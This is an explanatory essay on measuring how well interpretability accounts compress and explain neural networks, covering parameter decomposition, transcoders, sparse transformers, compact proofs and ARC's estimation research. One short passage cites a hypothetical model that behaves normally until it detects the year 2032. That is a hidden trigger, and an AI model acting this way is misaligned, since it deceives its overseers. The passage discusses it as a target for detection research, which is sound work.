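The language model has four layers and 67 million weights. More than half are in the table that translates word-pieces into activations and back, which Bushnaq and colleagues did not split. They split the other 28 million, which form 24 matrices, into at most 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 were in use after training. On average, the model needs 205 parts at each position in a text, or 2.1% of those in use. The second layer needs 19 of its 848, while the fourth needs 92 of 3,472.

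Many parts have recognisable jobs. In the second layer's attention, one part responds to the word "it" and another to conjunctions like "and" and "or". Two others, which the model needs at nearly every position, together direct its attention to the most recent words. Researchers usually attribute this job to attention heads that mostly attend to the previous word. The model has such a head, but the two parts spread the job over several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed parts of this kind one at a time, removing one of these two greatly reduced attention to recent words, but removing the other did not. They also changed which emoticons the model predicts by rewriting half of a single part by hand.

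They measured how well the model predicts new text when different amounts of each part are kept and the rest is left out. The last column gives the pretraining compute recovered, the measure on which the GPT-4 autoencoder scored 10%.

| What stays in the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every part at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
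| Needed parts, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Each part scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 82% figure describes the full set of parts. The fourth row describes the short account of a single input, which keeps only the needed parts. Its loss is 0.23 higher than the original model's, which typically cuts the probability of the right next word-piece by about a fifth. The 12% looks similar to the GPT-4 figure, although that autoencoder replaced the activations at a single layer and this method replaces all 24 matrices. The comparison is weak because the two language models differ so much in size, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn that it also assumes both made similarly efficient use of their training.

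They could have made the fourth row nearly match the original by training for it directly, but chose not to because parts trained this way can reproduce the outputs without capturing the computation. A low error is more convincing when the account wasn't trained to score well on that test.

The adversary did much more damage. The KL divergence was 0.83 after it had searched 20 steps for the worst combination, and rose to 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave every word-piece the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so by 160 steps the altered model was confidently wrong. The adversary can remove only parts labeled as unneeded in the account, so some combinations of those parts matter a great deal.

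Bushnaq and colleagues say the parts aren't as robust as they would like, and they don't know how robust the parts have to be. If the accounts of two inputs are faithful enough, the parts needed for either input should together handle both, and a researcher could keep merging accounts until they covered the whole network. Nobody has shown that these parts are robust enough for that. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a practical standard, which is that the parts should survive the removals people are likely to make.

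### Comparing parts with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four hidden layers at once, either with transcoders or with the needed parts. The parts raised the loss by less for the same number of active items, whether they counted items per matrix, items per hidden layer or the total number of weights involved. But they had trained the parts to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations, which favours the parts in a test of the final output.

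When they trained transcoders on the final output too, the parts lost their clear lead. The results then depended on whether each transcoder received the original model's activations or activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders.

| Method | Rise in loss, tested as trained | Rise in loss, tested the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | as low as 0.18 | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
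| Transcoders trained on activations with earlier errors | as low as 0.32 | about 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders beat the parts on the test the transcoders were trained for but did far worse on the other. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained together learn to compensate for one another's errors. A transcoder that had learned what its layer does would score about the same on both tests. The parts have an advantage here because they are pieces of the layer's own weights and were trained under many kinds of partial removal.

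They also tested whether each part has a coherent role. A language model saw several pieces of text on which a part was important and one on which it wasn't, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. When they counted only importances above 0.1, the parts scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way.

The number of parts in use hardly changed when Bushnaq and colleagues allowed more of them. They trained with half, one, two and four times the original limit, and each time about 6,500 to 7,000 parts were active at least once per million word-pieces, a stricter count than the one that gave 9,972. By contrast, the number of transcoder entries in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. Of the entries in a transcoder dictionary of about 4,000, 57% had more than one close match in a dictionary of about 32,000, which suggests that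 they were split into several entries in the larger one. In the equivalent comparison for parts, 2.7% had more than one close match.

The number of parts here seems to be set mostly by the network, whereas the shortest dictionary for a language model's activations keeps growing as the text grows. The removal requirement explains why. Suppose training reduced importance by splitting one mechanism into many specialised versions and labelling only one as needed at a time. The random and adversarial tests would leave some of the other versions switched on, and the output would be too large.

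The parts vary more between runs than their number does. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from other random starting points and matched each part with its closest counterpart, the average similarity was about 0.5 for the columns and rows separately and 0.28 for their products. Identical parts would score 1, and untrained parts scored about 0.13 for columns and rows and 0.01 for products. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81 or 0.61, depending on the type, but those trained on the final output scored 0.44 and 0.35. Bushnaq and colleagues think a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, description length can't be used to choose between them, and a claim that the network contains a particular part needs other support.

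### What 1,400 bits leave out

Suppose Bob already has the 9,972 parts, and Alice wants to tell him which ones the model needs at one position. Naming one part takes log2(9,972) = 13.3 bits, so naming 205 of them takes about 2,720. The order doesn't matter, which saves nearly 1,300 bits and leaves

log2(number of ways to choose 205 parts from 9,972) ≈ 1,400 bits

or about 7 bits per part. Alice could save more by using shorter codes for parts that the model needs almost everywhere. The 24 matrices at 8 bits per weight take about 226 million bits, so the list looks like an enormous compression.

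The list only tells Bob which weights to use. He also needs the text, at up to 15.6 bits per word-piece, and then has to do the multiplications. It makes no sense to send the model's outputs this way, since Alice could send the next word-piece itself in 15.6 bits. The 1,400 bits describe which parts of the network produced the output.

The count also leaves out the dictionary of parts. A part of a hidden layer contains 3,840 numbers and a part of an attention layer 1,536, so the parts in use contain between 15 million and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the matrices they came from. The dictionary is therefore about as long as the weights it describes, and the saving comes from needing only a small fraction of it at a time. Like an autoencoder's decoder, the dictionary adds very little length per word-piece when spread over enough text, but anyone who wants to understand the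 whole network still has to learn the parts. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model write a label of about eight words for each of the 10,000 busiest parts. Reading those labels would take about nine hours at the speed that Suzuki and Wang assume.

The 2026 method also needs a separate eight-layer transformer to decide which parts are needed for each input. Its published dimensions add up to about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It also uses the words on both sides of each position in the text, while the language model uses only the words so far. A researcher who has the list of needed parts for an input can check it by ablation without this extra network. To predict which parts a new input will need, she must either run the extra network or work out a simpler rule for each part.

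The 1,400 bits also don't cover how the parts combine, such as the curve that two simple parts can trace across a hidden layer. Bushnaq and colleagues made a preliminary study of these interactions and found signs that they are simpler than the worst case, but don't claim to have explained the model's full computation.

### Longer and shorter accounts of one model

The number of needed parts depends on how much error the training tolerates. By Bushnaq and colleagues' figures, the penalties on importance add up to about 0.22 per position, or 0.001 for each needed part. A part is labelled as needed, roughly, if leaving it out would raise the KL divergence by more than that. Leaving it out also saves the 7 or so bits used to name it. An ordinary two-part code for the model's outputs would give those bits the same weight as the bits needed to correct the output, and so would drop nearly every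 part. The training instead gives a bit of output error several thousand times the weight of a bit of naming.

Bushnaq and colleagues choose that exchange rate through the size of the penalty, since nothing in information theory sets it. They describe the penalty's size as one of the most sensitive settings. If it is too high, the account reproduces the model poorly, and if it is too low, too many parts stay active. The figure of 205 therefore depends on both the model and this choice.

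They suggest letting the reader choose the level of error instead. At present, the extra network mostly sorts parts into needed and unneeded, even though some parts affect the output much more than others. They propose training it to predict, for each part on each input, the level of error at which the part can be left out. A reader who asked for a rough account would see only the few parts with the largest effects. Lowering the tolerated error would add parts until the account matched the model's full performance. A single decomposition would then cover the whole trade-off between length and error, so an engineer and an auditor could read the same model at different levels of detail.

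The importance thresholds already do this crudely, since raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 raises the loss from 2.94 to 3.02. But the extra network wasn't trained for this purpose. A variable cut-off would also make every rough account a subset of a more detailed one, and the best short account may not be a subset. For the adding network, the best very short account of the answers is the formula (a + b) mod 113, and deleting circles from the clock procedure can't produce that formula.

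Another way to change the length is to group parts that work together. Bushnaq and colleagues choose the groups that minimise

Σ sᵢ × (log2 k + α × rᵢ)

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of positions at which the model needs group i, and rᵢ is the number of column-and-row products in the group. The first term is the cost of naming groups to a reader who has the whole dictionary. The second is the cost of sending the weights themselves to someone who wants to understand only one input. Larger groups make the list of names shorter but force the second reader to receive weights that this input doesn't need.

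The setting α decides how much the second reader counts. With 10,000 groups and α set to 10, merging two parts that the model needs equally often is worthwhile if each is needed more than 60% of the times the other is. With α set to 1, 13% is enough. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because they could usually interpret single parts. The method misses parts that work together at different positions in the text, as the parts of an attention layer often do.

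### Training a network to have short explanations

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to describe from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each unit then connects to only a few others.

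They tested the models on 20 simple two-choice tasks, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, the set of units and connections that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the models needed the circuit to do the task.

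The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit near the start of the network detects a quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies its type from the second. In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. The circuit for this task measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far.

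Averaging over a longer text weakens the signal, so this account predicts that the model will close a very long nested list with too few brackets, and the model did. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list also made the model close the list with two brackets. Very long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. These are good tests because the account led the researchers to errors that its own simple examples hadn't revealed.

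Gao and colleagues picked three tasks for close study because their circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Even so, the six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components that the simplified account leaves out have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

The whole sparse network doesn't have a short description. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, it takes about 11.4 bits to say where each one is. At 8 bits per value, each nonzero weight takes about 19 bits in total, while each weight in a dense network takes 8. Doubling the network's total size without adding nonzero weights adds roughly one bit per nonzero weight, because each one could be in twice as many places. But Gao and colleagues found that these larger networks predict code better and have smaller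 circuits, so the explanations of their behaviours get shorter even as the description of the whole network gets longer.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually. The same tests on Pythia-70m, a dense model, found far fewer. In a dense model, one weight often takes part in many circuits and does something different in each.

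Making a model sparser without changing its total number of weights makes it worse at predicting text. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to interpret, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. So Rudin's advice to replace a black box with a readable model works here only for small models.

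An account of a sparse model also isn't an account of the dense model that people use. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They then changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

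## Using proof length to test a short account

Ablation tests an account only on the inputs and removals that somebody tries, but a proof can cover every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose grading accounts by the proofs they make possible. They argue that someone who knows how a network works should be able to prove that it performs well without running it on every input.

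### How an account shortens a proof

The goal is to prove that a network answers correctly on at least a fraction b of its inputs. The brute-force proof runs the network on every input and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no knowledge of how the network works, but it is the longest proof. A bound of 0% is true of any network and takes no work to prove.

To do better than these, a researcher uses an account of the network to write a program that computes b from the weights. The proof consists of a general argument that the program never overstates any network's accuracy, plus the record of running the program on this network. Because the record is much longer than the argument, Gross and colleagues approximate the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They measure the proof's tightness by dividing b by the true accuracy.

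A false account can't push b above the network's true accuracy, because the program treats whatever the account leaves unexplained as behaving in the most harmful way possible. It counts an input as correct only if the right answer still scores highest. The adversary in Bushnaq and colleagues' method searches for a harmful combination and may miss the worst one, but a proof must cover them all.

For the adding network, this test favours the clock procedure over the shorter formula (a + b) mod 113. A researcher can compare the steps of the clock procedure with the weights. Using the formula alone, they would still have to check every input, because they need to prove that the network follows it.

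### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting points, to read a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head, no hidden layer and about 8,300 weights. On average, they answer correctly on 99.92% of lists.

The networks all learned much the same procedure. The attention head's weight on a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, so 50 gets about 480 times the weight of 45. The head then copies the number with the most weight to the output. The order of the list hardly matters.

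There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists. One of the proofs, which Gross and colleagues call cubic, checks far fewer. Take the list 50, 12, 31, 20. The network answers correctly if every wrong answer, such as 31, gets a lower logit than 50. The head's output is a weighted average over the four numbers, so multiplying the difference between the two logits by the total weight turns it into a sum with one term for each number:

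T(50) + T(12) + T(31) + T(20)

The wrong answer scores lower than the correct one if the sum is negative. If we ignore the order of the list, each term depends only on its own number, the wrong answer and the last number in the list. The last number appears in every term because the network makes its prediction at that position.

Two simpler lists also end in 20. The sum for 50, 12, 12, 20 is T(50) + 2T(12) + T(20), and the sum for 50, 31, 31, 20 is T(50) + 2T(31) + T(20). The sum for the original list, 50, 12, 31, 20, is the average of these two. If both are negative, the original is too, so a network that gets the two simpler lists right must also get the original right.

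The proof therefore needs to check only lists made of a largest number, a last number and some copies of one other number. There are at most 64 × 64 × 64 × 4, or about a million, such combinations. Dropping the impossible ones and the duplicates leaves about 179,000 cases, or one for every 94 lists. Order has a slight effect, so the program assumes the worst order in each case. It also computes the network's internal tables once and looks up values in them instead of running the whole network each time. The resulting proof takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%, averaged over the 151 networks.

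Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force takes 2⁴⁷ operations, which would make the cubic proof 4 million times shorter. Their estimate looks too high. One run of a network this size takes roughly 66,000 operations, so running all the lists should take about a trillion, which would make the cubic proof closer to 30,000 times shorter.

Most of that saving has little to do with what the networks learned. The argument about averages holds for any one-layer transformer without a hidden layer, even an untrained one. The cubic proof uses only one learned fact, that order hardly matters, and its guarantee would be weaker without it.

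### Length against tightness

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies. All except brute force and the cubic proof use more of the learned procedure. For example, numbers well below the largest get so little weight that one worst-case check can cover all of them. Some strategies also replace the table of attention scores with a single pattern in which the score depends only on the size of the number.

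| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Treating small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, with simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| The same, with a shorter check of what the simplification leaves out | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The last column is their measure of how much understanding a proof uses. It counts the numbers someone would still have to look up to know what the network does, assuming the structure in the account is right. For brute force, these are the 64 logits for each of 16.8 million lists, or about a billion numbers. For the cubic proof, they are the entries in five tables.

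Shorter proofs left fewer dimensions unexplained, a correlation Gross and colleagues call suggestive. But the number of unexplained dimensions doesn't measure description length. The five tables hold about 12,800 numbers, more than the network has weights, so the cubic proof's account isn't short when measured in bits.

Shorter proofs also gave weaker guarantees, and across all the strategies, proofs that used more understanding of the network had worse bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to lossy compression, because a proof that relies more on a short account has to allow for more error unless the network fits the account exactly. A fair comparison therefore holds proof length fixed. Among proofs that used the single attention pattern, the guarantee was tighter for networks whose scores followed the pattern more closely. In the group of proofs where this was clearest, closeness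 of fit explained 41% of the variation in the guarantee (R² = 0.41). A network one standard deviation closer to the pattern than average had a guarantee only about 2.6 percentage points higher.

The reduction in computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. For lists of 20 numbers, there are about 10³⁶ possibilities, and brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof guarantees 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes. Testing a few thousand random lists would give a closer estimate, but only for lists drawn in the same way. Because the proof bounds the accuracy on separate groups of lists, researchers can also work out a guarantee for a different mix of those groups, including one that an opponent chooses.

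Proof length has some of the same weaknesses as description length. It depends on the proof system, just as description length depends on the language. Gross and colleagues also assume exact arithmetic and leave the effect of rounding to later work.

### Small errors without structure

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues report is error that follows no pattern. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each close to a single simple pattern plus small leftovers. Simplifying each matrix separately would save the work of multiplying them. But when the team assumed the worst about how the leftovers combine, the upper limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

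The gap between typical and worst-case sizes can grow quickly with each matrix multiplication. Suppose we fill a matrix of 64 rows and 64 columns with +1 and −1 at random, then multiply it by a list of 64 random signs. Each result is a sum of 64 signs, most of which cancel, so its typical size is 8. If we know only that every entry has size 1, we must allow for a size of 64. After three such matrices, the typical size is 8³ = 512 and the worst case is 64³ = 262,144.

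Multiplying out the matrices would reveal the true size of the errors, but the short proof is meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues speculate that often no short description explains why random errors fail to build up. Small errors like these add only a few bits of corrections to a two-part code, but a proof has to assume they combine in the worst possible way. A short account can therefore be nearly right about a network and still produce no useful guarantee.

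### Modular addition and shuffles

Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend using compact proofs to evaluate any account of a network's mechanism, however it was produced. Researchers have since tried them on networks that other groups had already explained.

Nanda and colleagues had described what goes into the adding network's hidden layer and what comes out, but not how its units turn one into the other. Researchers therefore had to run the layer on every pair of numbers to confirm what it did. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a variant that adds modulo 59 and has fixed attention, so its hidden layer receives the average of the two numbers' positions on the circle.

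They found that the hidden layer approximates the area under a curve. Each of the 512 units has its own angle φ and contributes one rectangle to the area. As the number of units grows, the sum of the rectangles approaches an integral with a known value:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

Here ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, k is one of the network's frequencies, and φ runs over a full circle. The right-hand side is the cosine that the clock procedure computes for a candidate answer c.

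This account replaces a check of all 3,481 pairs with one pass over the units. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so the width and position of each rectangle limit how far it can be from the true area. For the four frequencies in the main network, Yip and colleagues proved limits of 48% to 70% of the size of the integral, and found by brute force that the actual error was 3% to 5%. Wide and narrow rectangles partly cancel each other's errors, and the researchers don't know how to calculate the cancellation quickly. The proof covers only the hidden layer's arithmetic, not how often the whole network adds correctly.

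They repeated the work on 151 networks. In 100 of them, every unit used the same frequency for its input and output, as the account requires. Among those 100, the actual errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. For those frequencies, the median proven limit on the error was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses proofs to compare rival accounts of how a type of network works. The networks take two shuffles of five objects and output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 shuffles, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. One earlier group had explained such networks as multiplying matrices that represent the shuffles. Another had argued that each unit responds in the same way to whole families of related shuffles.

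Wu and colleagues found that the units work with small sets of points that the shuffles rearrange among themselves, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Each unit handles one pair of points. This explains why networks learn one of two equally large matrix representations far more often than the other, which was a puzzle in the earlier work. The more common one needs a set of 5 points, and so at least 25 units, while the other needs 10 points and 100 units.

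Their program starts turning the account into a proof by building an ideal network that follows it exactly. By symmetry, the ideal network's logit for the right answer exceeds the others by the same margin on every input, so one run is enough to measure it. The program then computes a bound on how far the real network's logits can be from the ideal ones, and counts the inputs on which the difference is too small to change the answer.

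On 100 networks, this took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 for brute force. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 of them but 0% for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of the networks didn't fit the account. For example, some lacked units for certain pairs of points. The guarantee averaged 91.7% across the 55 networks where they found no such departure. The failed proofs exposed gaps in the account that a high average score could have hidden.

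The account based on families of shuffles gave a guarantee of 0% for all 100 networks. That doesn't make it false, and Wu and colleagues confirm that its observations about single units hold in every network they examined. But it doesn't specify enough about how the units combine, and a proof has to assume the worst about whatever is unspecified. A guarantee can also be low because someone translated an informal account into a program badly. Wu and colleagues conclude that a tight guarantee is strong evidence for an account, while a useless one is only weak evidence against it. Ablation-style tests had the opposite weakness, since those that had seemed to support the older account gave similar results on a network it couldn't describe.

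### Estimates instead of guarantees

Gross and colleagues suggest handling structureless errors by replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, has made such estimates its main programme. In the made-up example with three random matrices, the estimate would be about 512 instead of the worst-case 262,144, and it would be wrong if somebody had arranged the signs.

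The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes the programme as it stood in 2025. The aim is to estimate a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as running it on random inputs for the same computing time. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions are all true, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately by sampling takes about 3 million runs in total, whereas sampling until the catastrophe occurs would take about 10¹⁸.

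The Center conjectures that every network has an explanation that makes this possible and is at most proportional in length to the network's weights. It calls this the matching sampling principle. The Center hopes to shorten the computation rather than the explanation, which can be as long as the network and as hard for people to read, because an algorithm will use it.

In a first version of the principle, the best explanation would have been the average output itself, written as a single number that the algorithm could simply repeat. The Center closed this loophole by splitting the input into two parts and requiring the algorithm to estimate the average over one part for randomly chosen values of the other, so the explanation can't just list one answer. Description length has a similar problem, since the shortest message that answers one question may contain no information about how the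 network works.

The Center also requires the estimate to be "mechanistic", which it doesn't define formally but which roughly means that the algorithm must deduce the result from the network's structure. Suppose a network with n-bit inputs outputs 1 on the hundred inputs the algorithm checks, and nothing in the structure suggests an output other than 0 elsewhere. The algorithm should then estimate the average output as 100/2ⁿ, whereas random sampling that drew the same inputs would give an estimate of 1. The algorithm doesn't have to check that the explanation it receives is true, as a compact proof does.

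The newest result comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026). The paper estimates the average output of networks made only of hidden layers, for random inputs that follow a bell curve, without running any input through the network. The method starts with a summary of the inputs and computes a new summary after each layer. The simplest summary contains the average activation of each unit, the next adds how pairs of units vary together, and further levels describe departures from a bell curve. Each level adds computation and reduces the error.

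Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, a sufficiently wide network and a small enough target error, the best version of the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions. In experiments with the usual activation function, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

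These networks had random weights, so they had no learned behaviour to explain. The result shows that a summary of the activations can replace a large number of test runs, but it doesn't show that a short account of learned behaviour can. The Center doesn't expect the same method to work on trained weights, because the parts of the summary that the method drops may then be the largest. By late 2025 the Center had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer where only the final weights are trained.

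Neither approach has been scaled beyond toy models. The compact proofs cover trained networks with one layer and simple mathematical tasks, and Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether the proofs can extend further. The largest networks in the 2026 experiments have about 330,000 weights, compared with 67 million in the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments in which the Center's researchers tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from transformers with one to four layers. The Center's methods also need an exact mathematical description of the inputs. Wu and colleagues suggest board games, formal mathematics and simulated environments as suitable cases, but nobody has such a description of the text that people type into a chatbot.

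A limit on the explanation's length would force a choice about what to include. Hilton's example of a rare failure is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. In a discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critic points out that such behaviour may make no difference to the model's performance in training. A method for finding explanations would have to include that behaviour within the length limit while leaving out countless other details that don't affect performance either. A researcher who has since rejoined the Center replied that it had "much clearer answers" to most of these questions in 2026, but didn't know whether the critic would find them more comforting.

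## Short descriptions that do not explain

Some short, accurate descriptions of a network clearly don't help people understand it, which is a problem for the view that understanding a network just means having such a description. People who hold this view can answer each case, but usually by adding a requirement besides length and accuracy.

### Smaller copies

Engineers routinely compress networks by quantising them (storing each weight in fewer bits), pruning them (deleting weights that make little difference) or distilling them (training a smaller network to imitate their outputs). Storing the adding network's weights at 8 bits instead of 32 would cut the file from 7.3 million bits to 1.8 million. The network would probably give the same answers, but it would be no easier to understand.

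Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, discuss networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled images. Researchers can't easily compress these networks below about 100,000 free parameters, and Lillicrap and Kording say that people can't understand the compressed versions in any meaningful way. At 32 bits each, 100,000 parameters take 3.2 million bits, which a person could read in about seven hours at the speed Suzuki and Wang assume, so a list of them must be useless for some reason other than its length.

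One reply is that these copies are hardly compressed. The 8-bit file is a quarter as long as the original, while the clock procedure is more than 7,000 times shorter than the original. The 8-bit file even provides a little understanding, because if 8 bits per weight are enough, the network doesn't depend on fine differences between weights.

Compression works for the adding network because a much shorter description of it exists. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that one exists for networks with broad abilities. In tic-tac-toe, a player can avoid losing by following three rules, although there are 255,168 possible games. In Go, people have long tried to write down the rules of good play and have largely failed, because any short list leaves out many rules that would each improve it. Much knowledge of the world is also hard to compress. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and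 that children and clowns often hold them, and none of these facts follows from the others.

If a network stores millions of facts, its shortest description might be another network. On the view that understanding is simply compression, that second network would be the best possible explanation of the first. Wilkenfeld's definition excludes the second network because it requires a person who can hold the description in mind and use it, not because of the network's length.

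### The training recipe

A network's training recipe can be much shorter than its weights and still determine them exactly. For the adding network, a Python program of 100 lines with 40 characters each would take 32,000 bits. It can specify the architecture, the training procedure and the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the choice of training pairs. It can compute the answers to those pairs with the formula. The program is over 200 times shorter than the weight file, but anyone who runs it with the same software and hardware should get all 226,800 weights. The recipe therefore reproduces every activation and every answer, including the mistakes.

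Lillicrap and Kording argue that people can currently understand neural networks at the level of the recipe for building and training them. Researchers understand the code and can teach it to students, but nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels able to say how a trained network recognises a cat or chooses a move in Go, even with all the weights available. The recipe also lets people build variants and predict roughly how they will behave, whereas a trained network is of little use beyond its own task to someone who doesn't know how it learned. They recommend that neuroscientists likewise study how brains learn and develop instead of trying to interpret individual connections.

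Trained networks may have a compact description. A good one would probably let people write a strong image classifier or Go player directly, without any training. Nobody can do this for a large network, though anyone can write the clock procedure for modular addition as a program.

A reader can't tell from the recipe what the network learned. Nobody could have looked at the seeds of Nanda and colleagues' five networks and predicted which frequencies each would use. The number of training passes matters even more, because the adding network memorised its training pairs long before it could add. Two recipes that differ by a digit or two can therefore produce networks that need completely different explanations.

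For most networks, the recipe is short only if the reader already has the training data. Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody can usefully communicate the data, since a person who heard every image and its label described still wouldn't grasp the whole collection. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) treats this as a problem for the approach and raises the question of whether a description of vision has to include all of ImageNet. ImageNet's training photographs take up more than 100 gigabytes, several hundred times as much as the weights of AlexNet, a network trained on them. The review also points out that only certain sets of weights work well, so people might be able to give a shorter description of what those sets have in common.

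Someone who equates understanding with compression can reply that the training recipe can't be used to understand the network, just as no one would learn how AlphaZero plays by rerunning its training.

### Programs that take too long

The physicist Charles Bennett devised a measure, called logical depth, of how much computation it takes to produce an object from its shortest descriptions. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he gives the example of the second million digits of pi. They look random, and a program that lists them needs about 3.3 million bits. A much shorter program computes pi, throws away the first million digits and prints the next million, but it takes far more computation to run.

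A blog post by Bennett, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), defines an object as d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is at least s bits longer than it needs to be. A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short program can print it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because the shortest program just lists it. The digits of pi may be deep, but nobody has ruled out a program for them that is both short and fast.

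By this definition, the adding network's weights look deep. The only short way we know to produce them is to repeat the training, which takes long, and the quick way is to copy them from a long list. The network's answers are shallow, because the formula for them is short and quick to compute.

Bennett doesn't consider a long running time a defect. He argues that if the shortest program is the most plausible explanation of an object, its running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history. A fossil is deep because it could plausibly exist only after a long evolution. His view makes sense if we want to know how the weights came to have their values, which the recipe does explain. But someone who wants to know how the network will respond to a new input needs an account she can use quickly.

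A description can be short but impractical to use. An example is Chaitin's Omega, the probability that a program typed at random will eventually stop. Someone who knew its first 30 binary digits could work out which programs of up to 30 bits ever stop. She would run all possible programs side by side, adding up the probabilities of those that had stopped, until the total reached the value of those 30 digits. Any program of up to 30 bits still running would never stop, since stopping would push the total above Omega. Those 30 bits could therefore replace a table with up to two billion entries. But as the number of digits grows, the time needed to reach the total grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

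To exclude such descriptions, we have to count running time as well as length. Finzi and colleagues do this by ignoring programs that take more than a set number of steps. We could also add a penalty for each step, but we would then have to decide how many steps count as one bit. Bennett avoids this choice by keeping length and time separate.

### One made-up part for every input

Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a lookup table with one made-up part for every training input. The table gives a short account of each input but is useless for explaining the network. They point out that it can even meet the requirement that the parts add up to the original weights, because an extra part that no input needs can supply the difference.

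If the made-up decomposition has one part for each of a million inputs, naming the part that an input needs takes 20 bits. The real decomposition uses 205 parts at one position in a text, and naming them takes about 1,400 bits, 70 times as many.

Counting the bits in the parts themselves solves this problem when there are many inputs. If each made-up part contains 3,840 numbers, like the real parts of a hidden layer, it takes about 31,000 bits at 8 bits per number. A million of them would take 31 billion bits, over a hundred times as many as the weights they are supposed to explain. But with fewer than about 7,400 inputs, the made-up parts would take fewer bits than the weights, if we leave out the extra part that no input uses. A researcher who judged accounts on a few thousand prompts could then prefer the made-up parts, although they would fail on the next prompt.

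### The right answers by another method

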